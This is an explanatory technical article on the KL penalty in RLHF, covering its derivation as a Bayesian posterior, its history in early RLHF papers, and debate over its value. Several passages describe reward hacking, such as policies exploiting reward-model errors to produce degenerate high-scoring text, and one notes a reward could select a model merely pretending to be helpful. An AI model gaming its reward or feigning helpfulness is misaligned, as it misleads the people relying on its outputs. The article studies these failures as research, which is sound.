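# The KL Penalty in RLHF and Its Effects on Reward Hacking, Output Quality and Diversity

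## What the KL penalty is and what it was added to do

The KL penalty is a term in the training objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. It lowers the model's reward in proportion to how far its distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed earlier model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who defined the underlying measure. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular way to restrain the optimisation and as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that developers have often left the penalty out when training reasoning models on answers a program can check.

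Researchers have credited the penalty with limiting the damage from errors in the reward, keeping text fluent and keeping it varied. All three claims are older than today's chat assistants, and the papers that first made them did not test everything they claimed.

### The three steps of RLHF

A language model that has only been pretrained predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary internet text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes a three-step remedy.

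The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which labelers write good responses and the model trains to reproduce them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate network learned from those comparisons to give any prompt x and response y a single score, r(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the training loss is

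−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. A gap between two scores therefore has a definite meaning. A gap of 1 is a prediction that people would pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model, called the policy π from here on, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in these papers proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. No person judges the responses used in these updates. The score is a proxy, equal to a response's true quality plus an error. The InstructGPT reward model learned mostly from comparisons between outputs of supervised models, so its errors may be large on text unlike those outputs. Optimising for high scores will then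 produce responses that score well because of the error, and raising the score in this way is called reward hacking.

The usual answer is to maximise a penalised objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the SFT model from which the policy started, and the coefficient β sets how much reward must come with each unit of drift. Implementations commonly fold the penalty into the reward of each sampled response:

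R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.05. If the policy produces a response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often as the reference would, the penalty lowers that response's score by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the policy produces a response less often than the reference would, the score rises a little. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, because KL divergence is never negative. The distribution that maximises the whole objective is proportional to π_ref times exp(r/β), and much of the theory of the penalty relies on this closed form.

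### KL divergence, nats and direction

Take a model with a choice of just two next tokens. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average, over tokens drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

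A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, as a bit is with base-2 logarithms. The token terms add up over a response, so twenty-four tokens, each with a shift like this one, come to 4.6 nats.

Lambert points out that KL divergence, which practitioners often call "KL distance", is not a true distance, partly because swapping the two distributions changes its value. RLHF penalises the reverse KL, which averages over samples from the policy, whereas the forward KL averages over samples from the reference model.

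| Policy π | Reference π_ref | Reverse KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Forward KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.685 | 2.761 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.999, 0.001) | 2.761 | 0.685 |

In the middle row, the policy has almost stopped producing a token that the reference produced half the time. Reverse KL stays small because the policy rarely samples that token, so it contributes little to the average. Forward KL is four times as large because half of the reference's samples are now nearly impossible under the policy. In the bottom row, the policy has started producing a token that the reference almost never produced, and the two values are swapped, with reverse KL now the larger.

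The usual penalty, reverse KL, is large when a policy often produces responses that are rare under the reference model, but relatively small when it drops responses the reference produces. If a policy keeps only some of the reference's responses, in their old proportions, its reverse KL is minus the log of the total probability the reference gave them. Dropping half of the reference's probability gives a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, and dropping 99% gives 4.6.

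Reverse KL is also more convenient, because training already generates samples from the policy and the reference model only has to score them. Forward KL appears in supervised fine-tuning, which Lambert shows amounts to minimising the forward KL between the example data and the model.

### The penalty and PPO's clipping

PPO has its own restraint on policy changes, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games, with no pretrained model to stay close to. PPO collects a batch of samples from the current policy, saves a copy of that policy as π_old, and makes several passes over the batch. For each action (in a language model, each token), it computes the ratio π/π_old. Once the ratio has moved past 1 + ε or 1 − ε in the direction that raises the objective,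 with ε typically 0.2, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. PPO then collects a new batch with the updated policy, which becomes the new π_old.

Because the permitted interval moves with the policy, clipping controls how fast the policy drifts but not how far. A token whose probability grows by a fifth with every batch would go from 1% to 38% in twenty batches without ever leaving the interval. Stiennon and colleagues trained their smaller model on a million episodes in batches of 512, which is nearly 2,000 batches.

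The names add to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also tried a "KL penalty" as an alternative to clipping. Like clipping, it compared the new policy with π_old, but it averaged over π_old's samples, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the current policy's. It scored somewhat below clipping on their seven robotics tasks. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) later proved in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. The difference that matters for RLHF is that clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, while the RLHF penalty compares it with the fixed reference.

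### Where the three purposes came from

Keeping a generator close to a frozen copy of itself predates RLHF on language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then improved it by reinforcement learning against hand-written rules of music theory. They did not trust such rules to capture good music, so they borrowed KL-control from control theory and penalised divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. They wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs, and noted that the KL term would also favour varied output.

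Notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% of the total to almost none, and listeners preferred the new melodies. But the listening test compared only the untuned network and three tuned variants, all tied to the original network. It didn't include a network trained on the rules alone, so we cannot tell from it what the KL term contributed. One of the two best-liked variants lacked the part of the objective that favours variety, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the variant that had it. Jaques and colleagues did train a network on the rules alone, and the original network found its notes about as probable as random ones. This is limited evidence for the KL term, because the KL objective directly rewards notes that the original network finds probable. In a further task, designing drug-like molecules, they found that the model could exploit the reward by repeatedly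 writing the one-letter molecule "N", and they dealt with this by changing the reward.

The variety-favouring part becomes explicit in Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, who applied KL-control to chatbots and split the penalty in two:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y | x)] + H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. In the two-token example, the log π_ref term is −0.693 and the entropy term is 0.500. The log π_ref term favours realistic text, and the entropy term discourages collapse into a few stock replies. "Entropy bonus", a common description of the penalty, is complete only when the reference is uniform, as in the example, because the log π_ref term is then constant. Real language models are far from uniform, and the log π_ref term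 alone is highest for a policy that always gives the reference's most likely response.

Without the KL term, the chatbot learned to ask a question at every turn and to use all 30 available tokens. With the term, human ratings of fluency rose from 2.36 to 3.24 on a seven-point scale. However, the tuned chatbots received no better ratings for quality than the pretrained reference model.

Two months later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the penalty to RLHF on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on people's choices among four responses. The paper lists all three purposes of the KL term: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy from straying too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it was "an important part of the task definition." Labelers in those tasks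 picked the happiest or most vivid continuation of a story, and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance.

An appendix shows what happened without the penalty. With a sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy continued three different story openings with the same string of words, "These These These sound flowed instantly" and so on. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus changed the words but still produced gibberish. The classifier rated the output of both policies 99.97% positive. Evidently, neither PPO's limit on each update nor the entropy bonus, at least at the one strength shown, kept the text fluent, so the log π_ref half of the KL penalty is probably what does.

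A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus that encourages exploration and deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and it stops the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". Their list no longer includes coherence, presumably because labelers now judged the summary as a whole. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gives only one reason, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in the proxy reward lower the true reward. When the InstructGPT models did worse on standard language benchmarks, the researchers added a separate term, based on pretraining text, to recover the lost performance.

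The list of purposes thus shrank from three to two to one, but no experiment in these papers showed that a purpose should be dropped. The stated purposes are design rationales, each written for a particular task. To treat one as a finding, a reader has to know what the penalised policy was compared with, and at what β.

Whether the penalty seems to help can depend on what the trained model is compared with. The 2019 chatbots trained with the penalty earned higher ratings than those trained without it. Compared with the model they started from, they drew more of the user reactions that the reward counted, such as positive sentiment, but earned no better ratings for quality. Similarly, "preserves diversity" could mean that a policy's responses are more varied than an unpenalised policy's or that they are as varied as the reference's, and a policy may well meet only one of these standards.

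A β value alone is also hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's samples, so their β of 0.1 for news summaries subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation per nat. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 with a reward in log-odds of human preference, so raising the predicted preference from 50% to just over 51% offsets the penalty for one nat of drift. With this β, their two final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from the reference. Discarding 99% of the reference's responses produces a divergence of only 4.6 nats, so both policies could be very narrow, but only a direct measurement of variety could show whether they were.

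## The Bayesian derivation of what the penalty aims for

If training on the penalised objective ran to completion, it would end at the distribution obtained by reweighting each response in the reference policy by exp(r/β). As Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), this distribution is the posterior from updating the reference policy on evidence about reward. The algebra is uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about how much the Bayesian interpretation explains.

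### The optimum without a penalty

Korbak and colleagues first consider the objective without the penalty. For a single prompt, the expected reward is the average reward of all possible responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If one response scores higher than every other, moving probability to it from any other response raises the average, so the optimal policy gives it all the probability. If several responses tie for the top score, any split among them is optimal, and all other responses get zero probability.

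Even if the reward measured quality perfectly, the optimal policy would still give the same response every time. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat "distribution collapse" as a separate problem from reward hacking. They also separate it from poor exploration, since a policy that had tried every possible response would still end up giving only one.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to want a full distribution even for tasks where a single best output might seem enough, such as summarization and translation. The first is that the distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty. The second is that a model's most probable output is often poor, so methods that compare many samples do better. This second reason concerns the most probable response, not the one with the highest true reward, so it doesn't quite address the case of a perfect reward.

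An experiment in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) comes close to pure reward maximisation. They trained GPT-2 without a KL penalty. The reward was the original GPT-2's probability of the text if a classifier rated the text very positive, and zero otherwise. All 10,000 samples from the trained model were the same text, which began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The text is fluent and positive, which is roughly what the reward was meant to produce, so the repetition comes from maximising the reward.

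### Rewriting the objective as divergence from a target

Now put the penalty back. The steps below follow the proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* by Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026). They apply to one prompt at a time, so the prompt drops out of the notation, and every expectation runs over responses y drawn from the policy π. Writing out the KL divergence gives

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

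Take β outside, and write r/β as the log of exp(r/β), so that everything fits inside one logarithm:

J(π) = β E[log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y))].

The numerator is positive for every response the reference can produce, but it does not sum to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),  π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

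The numerator is then Z times π*(y). Substituting this in, and separating the two logs, gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term, and maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the target π* is the unique optimum, with a value of β log Z. Any other policy falls short of that value by β times its divergence from π*.

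The penalty contains the policy's KL divergence from the reference, where training starts, while the last equation contains its KL divergence from the target, where training should end. The policy has to move away from the reference to reach the target, so a rising KL penalty during training is not in itself a sign of failure.

The result requires Z to be finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper bound. It also assumes that the policy can represent π*. A network with limited capacity may be unable to, and the optimum is then the distribution closest to π* in reverse KL among those the network can represent.

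*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same target with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint (here, that probabilities sum to 1). The derivation also gives a test for the optimum, since at π* the penalised reward r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value, β log Z, for every response. A high-reward response has become so much more common than it was under the reference that the penalty cancels its advantage, and moving probability between responses no longer increases the objective. Fan adds that practical RLHF algorithms optimise approximations to this objective and need not reach the target.

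### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the rarest. At β = 1, the unnormalised weights are

0.90 × e⁰ = 0.900,  0.09 × e¹ = 0.245,  0.01 × e² = 0.074.

They sum to Z = 1.219, and dividing by Z gives a target of about (0.74, 0.20, 0.06). Smaller values of β produce very different targets from the same reference and rewards:

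| Distribution | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Target, β = 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.62 | 2.97 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

The objective values at β = 1 confirm the ranking. The target scores log Z = 0.198. The untrained reference scores 0.11, all from reward, because its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always gives the third response gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of ln 100 = 4.61, for a total of −2.61. At β = 0.1, the same policy's penalty would be only 0.46, and the policy is almost identical to the target for that β.

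Ratios between responses are often easier to work with than the probabilities themselves, because Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Under the reference, the odds of the third response against the first are 1 to 90. At β = 1, the reward gap of 2 multiplies those odds by e², or 7.4, so the third response remains much less likely than the first. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e²⁰, about 485 million. Halving β or doubling every reward squares the multiplier, while adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged.

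Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their summarisation work, where a reward gap of just 1, or a predicted preference of about 73%, gives the same factor of 485 million. When two summaries are equally likely under the reference, a fairly modest human preference between them becomes a near-certain choice in the target, which leaves little room for variety.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

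Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The formula for π* has the same form. The reference policy is the prior, since it describes what the model would write before training on the reward. The factor exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, Z is the normalising constant, and π* is the posterior.

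However, a likelihood has to be the probability of some event, and a reward is just a score. Control as inference, a framework that treats choosing good actions as a problem in probability, supplies the event. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the framework for agents that act over many time steps. It gives each step a yes/no variable O, which records whether the agent acted optimally, and defines the probability that O = 1 as the exponential of the reward. Levine concedes that this definition may at first look "peculiar and arbitrary", but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a natural posterior.

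For a language model, one such variable per response is enough:

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Levine therefore subtracts the maximum reward from every reward, which leaves the target unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and at β = 1 the three responses count as optimal with probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1.

Suppose the reference model writes a response in each round, and a biased coin flip then determines whether that response counts as optimal. The target π* is the distribution of responses in the optimal rounds, which make up 16.5% of the total. The first response accounts for 0.90 × 0.135 = 12.2 of those percentage points, or 74% of the optimal rounds. It has this large share despite having the lowest reward because the reference model writes it 90% of the time.

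Nobody observes such a coin in RLHF. Fan uses more cautious terms than Korbak and colleagues, calling exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the target a "Gibbs posterior", which is the result of a generalised form of Bayesian updating where a score can be used in place of a likelihood.

Levine's version also differs from RLHF in using a uniform prior over actions, which reduces the KL penalty to an entropy bonus. Levine notes that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because a non-uniform prior can go into the reward instead. For a language model, this means adding β log π_ref(y) to the reward and keeping the entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues split the penalty into the same two parts for their chatbots.

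### The objective as an evidence lower bound

In the Bayesian reading, the evidence is that O = 1. Its overall probability, p(O = 1), is the average chance that a response from the reference counts as optimal. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalised objective is a lower bound on the log of this number. Start from the definition, then multiply and divide by π(y) so that the sum becomes an average over the policy's responses:

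log p(O = 1) = log Σ π_ref(y) p(O = 1 | y) = log E[π_ref(y) p(O = 1 | y) / π(y)].

Jensen's inequality states that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Moving the log inside therefore gives

log p(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)/β] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = J(π)/β.

Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*), the same divergence as before, so raising the bound is equivalent to moving π closer to the posterior. Variational inference does this by choosing a family of distributions that is easy to sample from and adjusting its parameters to maximize the bound. In RLHF, the family is the set of distributions that the network's weights can produce.

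In the example at β = 1, log p(O = 1) is −1.80, and the bound reaches this value only for the target policy. The bound is −1.89 for the untrained reference and −4.61 for the policy that always gives the third response.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns a search for the single best response into the approximation of a whole distribution, and that this explains why RLHF models stay fluent and varied. The derivation supports the claim about approximating a distribution, but whether this explains the fluency and variety depends on β. At β = 0.1, the exact posterior in the example gives the same response more than 99.9% of the time.

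### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view most for separating two decisions. Modelling means choosing a target distribution through the reference model, the reward and β. Inference means trying to sample from something close to that target. A model may disappoint because the target was bad or because training missed a good target, and the remedies differ. If the target is bad, a more accurate optimiser does not help and can make the result worse.

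The simplest target comes from a yes/no rule, such as a ban on curse words. Let b(y) be 1 if a response obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The target is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the reference gives to acceptable responses. Khalifa and colleagues define b this way. Korbak and colleagues print the two values the wrong way round, with b = 1 for text that contains a curse, and the slip survives in Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). Taken literally, their formula describes a model that always curses.

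If the rule forbids the first response in the three-response example, the target is (0, 0.9, 0.1), and the two remaining responses keep their old ratio of nine to one. This target is the reference distribution conditioned on the response being acceptable, so we can describe it in Bayesian terms without inventing a variable. β doesn't affect the target, because a forbidden response in effect has a reward of minus infinity.

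Rejection sampling can produce responses from this target without any training. It draws a response from the reference, discards it if it breaks the rule, and tries again. The method extends to graded rewards by accepting each response with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Accepting a response corresponds to O = 1, so the share of accepted draws equals p(O = 1). In the example, each accepted response takes about 6 draws at β = 1 and about 100 at β = 0.1.

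Rejection sampling needs at least e^K draws on average to sample exactly from a target K nats away from the reference, so it soon becomes impractical as K grows. One of the two final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a divergence of 14 nats, which would require at least 1.2 million draws for each summary. Training also takes a lot of compute, but it happens once, and each later response then takes only one draw.

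Other sampling methods fall between these extremes. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from one candidate response to another by rules that, in the long run, make it visit each response in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. Khalifa and colleagues point out that it can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. Weighted decoding changes the next-token probabilities as the model writes.

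### Distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues built their method around the split between modelling and inference. The user states what should be true of the outputs on average, and the target is the distribution that meets those conditions with the least KL divergence from the original model. In one experiment, the original model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the condition required half to be about women.

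The target again has the form π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y))/Z, where φ(y) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. Unlike in RLHF, the user does not pick λ. The method solves for the value that gives φ the required average. Here each biography of a woman needs 12.5 times its old weight relative to the others, so λ = ln 12.5 = 2.53. RLHF would have the same target with φ as its reward and β = 1/2.53, about 0.40. With no penalty, the optimum would contain no biographies of men. Korbak's thesis makes the related criticism that RLHF's target is a by-product of the reward and of a β "without a clear meaning", whereas distributional control starts from a chosen target.

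For the inference step, Khalifa and colleagues minimised the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). The algorithm samples texts from a proposal model, which is initially the original model, and weights each text by its unnormalised target probability divided by its probability under the proposal. It then trains the policy to make the heavily weighted texts more probable. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than the current proposal is, it replaces the proposal.

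The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, well short of the 50% goal. Some of the shortfall may come from the target distribution, because Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting λ once the estimated share was within ten percentage points of the goal. The rest comes from inference, the step that trains the policy to match that distribution.

Their comparison with KL-penalised PPO shows more clearly how a policy can miss its target. The reward was 1 for text that the classifier rated very positive and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the target keeps all very positive texts in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model, whatever β is. Yet two texts made up 7,978 of 10,000 samples from the trained policy. Unless those two texts already made up most of GPT-2's very positive output, the policy had not reached its target, and the repetition was a failure of inference.

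Korbak and colleagues also argue that the divergence must be what makes RLHF succeed, because reinforcement learning without a divergence term degenerates, while distributional control, which minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning, works well. The PPO result complicates this argument. The PPO policy had a divergence term and still collapsed onto a few texts, so having the right target in the objective is evidently not enough to prevent collapse.

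### Sampling from the target without training the model

The target doesn't depend on any training method, so one can try to sample from it even without access to the model's weights. Hwang and colleagues did this for agents built on commercial models, which outsiders can query but not train. An agent here is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching an online shop and clicking on products, and sees the result of each. The prior is the unmodified agent's distribution over complete runs, and the target is that prior times exp(r/β), where r is now the total reward of the run.

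Rejection sampling can accept or reject a run only after it finishes. Agentic Monte Carlo instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which starts several runs in parallel. At chosen steps, it weights each run by its prospects and draws a new set of runs in proportion to the weights. Low-weight runs tend to disappear, while high-weight runs tend to be copied, and the copies then continue separately. If the weights are exact, the set of runs approaches a sample from π* as the number of runs grows.

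The correct measure of a run's prospects is the log of the average of exp(future reward/β) over all the ways the agent might continue. Hwang and colleagues approximated it by training a small open model on recorded runs to predict the ordinary future reward. They used 15 parallel runs and scored each method by its best run, so the natural comparison is "best of 15", which launches 15 independent runs and keeps the one with the highest reward.

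| Task | Agent's model | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over one run comes from having 15 attempts, but in the main results Agentic Monte Carlo beat best of 15 with every model and task except GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. With a small open model on SciWorld, 25 runs also outperformed training the same model with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. These scores show that the Bayesian view can lead to a useful method, but they are weaker evidence that the method samples accurately from π*, because picking the best run maximises reward further.

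Agents also complicate the derivation. The model writes every token of an ordinary chat response, but in an agent's run the environment supplies part of the text and may behave randomly. Levine shows that conditioning on optimality then reweights the environment's behaviour along with the agent's, as if the agent could influence random outcomes, and a policy derived this way takes excessive risks. Sequential Monte Carlo can discard unlucky runs when it has a simulator to repeat them in, but a trained policy that acts once in the real world cannot. For agents, penalised training therefore matches the posterior exactly only when the environment is deterministic.

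Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value model caused the loss on TextCraft. GPT-5.1 solved these tasks in short, confident runs, which gave the value model too little variety to learn from, and the value model then pruned some runs that would have succeeded.

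## How far to trust the Bayesian reading

It is a theorem that the optimum of the penalised objective is a Bayesian posterior. Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that the Bayesian view explains why RLHF works in practice and derives the penalty from first principles. Neither conclusion follows from the algebra alone. To support the first, we need evidence that trained models end up near the optimum. The second also depends on having a reason to want that optimum, and so to think that exp(r/β) is the right weight to give a reward model's score.

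### When a score counts as evidence

Korbak and colleagues describe a case in their appendix where the Bayesian reading is exact. The reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, so exp(r) is that probability and the target is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This requires only that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the texts rated 0.7 are inoffensive.

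With β = 0.1, the weight becomes the same probability raised to the tenth power. If two texts are equally likely under the reference and have ratings of 0.99 and 0.5, the target at β = 1 makes the first about twice as likely as the second. At β = 0.1, it makes the first 926 times as likely. That would be the correct update if ten independent judgements had all come out as "inoffensive", but the target uses a single classifier's judgement ten times.

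Whether this is a mistake depends on what the 0.5 means. If half of all readers would object to the text, then 0.5¹⁰ is the chance that ten readers picked at random would all accept it, and a designer might want a condition that strict. If the 0.5 instead reflects uncertainty about whether the text breaks a definite rule, running the classifier nine more times provides no new information.

Rewards in RLHF are further from a log-likelihood, because comparisons between responses determine only the differences between scores. The Bayesian reading is still sensible at β = 1, where the odds in the target between two responses that are equally likely under the reference equal the odds that a person prefers one to the other. A smaller β raises those odds to the power 1/β, so a modest preference becomes a near-certain choice at the β that Stiennon and colleagues used.

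The scores may not be calibrated to begin with. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which makes calibration worse.

If the reward were a calibrated log-likelihood, β would have to be 1, because Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once. The much smaller values used in practice reflect a decision about how hard to optimise. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

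### Runs that stop before the optimum

Even a well-chosen target describes a trained model only if training reaches it, and a reward curve that has levelled off is poor evidence that it has. A policy's penalised reward falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the target. At β = 0.05, a policy 10 nats from the target therefore falls short by only 0.5, which could be hard to notice.

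If training stops early, the policy may also fail to match the target for any value of β. Suppose two responses have a reward of 1 and reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and all other responses have a reward of 0. The target keeps the two good responses at a ratio of 2 to 1 for every β. Ordinary gradient ascent on a policy with one adjustable score per response changes each score in proportion to the response's current probability times its advantage over the average. The more likely good response therefore gains faster, and the ratio rises above 2. The penalty brings the ratio back to 2 only if training continues for long enough.

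Language models share their weights across responses, so this toy case is only suggestive. But it shows how training could make a policy narrower than its target distribution, as apparently happened to Khalifa and colleagues' PPO policy when two texts came to dominate its samples.

### Should a model settle on its best answer?

In 2022, Korbak presented the Bayesian argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The discussion there was mostly about whether the target is desirable.

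One commenter argued that a policy should often converge to the single output that seems best given the model's beliefs, and that any desired variety should come from the reward. For example, someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for solving it given that the earlier ones failed, which automatically lowers the reward for near-copies. The commenter considered matching the distribution of web text an indirect way to get the same result and said it "feels like more of a hack". The commenter still thought the penalty was useful for keeping the policy exploring and for slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

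Korbak replied that it may be unrealistic to assume a perfect reward model. Web text already contains a good deal of human knowledge and values, so adjusting the distribution of web text slightly may be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch. The reward model then has to be accurate only on text that resembles web text.

If the reward were perfect, the objection would be hard to answer. A model that always gives the same correct proof has no obvious defect, and a designer who values variety can include it in the reward. Korbak's reply has force when the reward is imperfect, but how much depends on β. Suppose good answers are a million times as likely under the reference as strings that exploit the reward model, and the exploits score 1 point higher. At β = 1, good answers remain about 370,000 times as likely as exploits in the target. At β = 0.05, the exploits are 485 times as likely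 as the good answers. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.07, so someone could hold Korbak's view of web text and still choose a β that gives that view almost no influence.

### Picking out a conditional of a predictor

Another reply in the discussion went further, arguing that if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, staying close to the data is principled, because the feedback only selects which of the model's predictions to read out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea at length.

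Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what some set of "cameras" would record, where the cameras are the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A conditional is the predictor's distribution given that some observation has occurred. A prompt creates a conditional directly. Given the opening of a news report, for example, the model predicts how the report would continue in the kind of world where that opening would appear. They list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to obtain a conditional, useful when the condition is easier to recognise than to write down.

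The Bayesian reading appeals most to people who expect human feedback to remain unreliable on hard questions. A policy that only maximises approval will produce whatever text earns the most, however bizarre. Conditioning the predictor on approval instead yields approved texts in proportion to their probability under the predictor, so bizarre ways of earning approval stay rare if they were rare to begin with.

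However, we can only condition on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, which doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there. Similarly, a reward based on ratings conditions on a rater's approval, whether or not the answer is true. Hubinger and colleagues also note that many conditionals fit the same reward. For example, a reward for helpfulness could select text by a helpful AI or by one pretending to be helpful. They suggest building the reward from the log of an estimated probability, which would make the Bayesian reading closer to literal. Failing that, they suggest giving the reward an upper bound, which limits how far the update can go.

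None of this establishes that RLHF produces conditioned predictors. Hubinger and colleagues say they are uncertain whether prediction is the best framework for models trained with RLHF. The theorem gives their proposal a well-defined target, which would be roughly what they want if β were near 1 and the reward were calibrated. At the β values of the early RLHF papers, the predictor would be conditioned on something like unanimous approval from ten or twenty raters. Such approval is unusual, so conditioning on it may pull the predictor towards unusual text.

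### PPO without a penalty, and agents

A commenter also questioned whether the penalty matters when the policy changes only a little. They expected any reasonable method of raising the reward while limiting change to work in that case. If PPO is tuned well, one could remove the penalty and let PPO's own limit on each update control how fast the policy moves.

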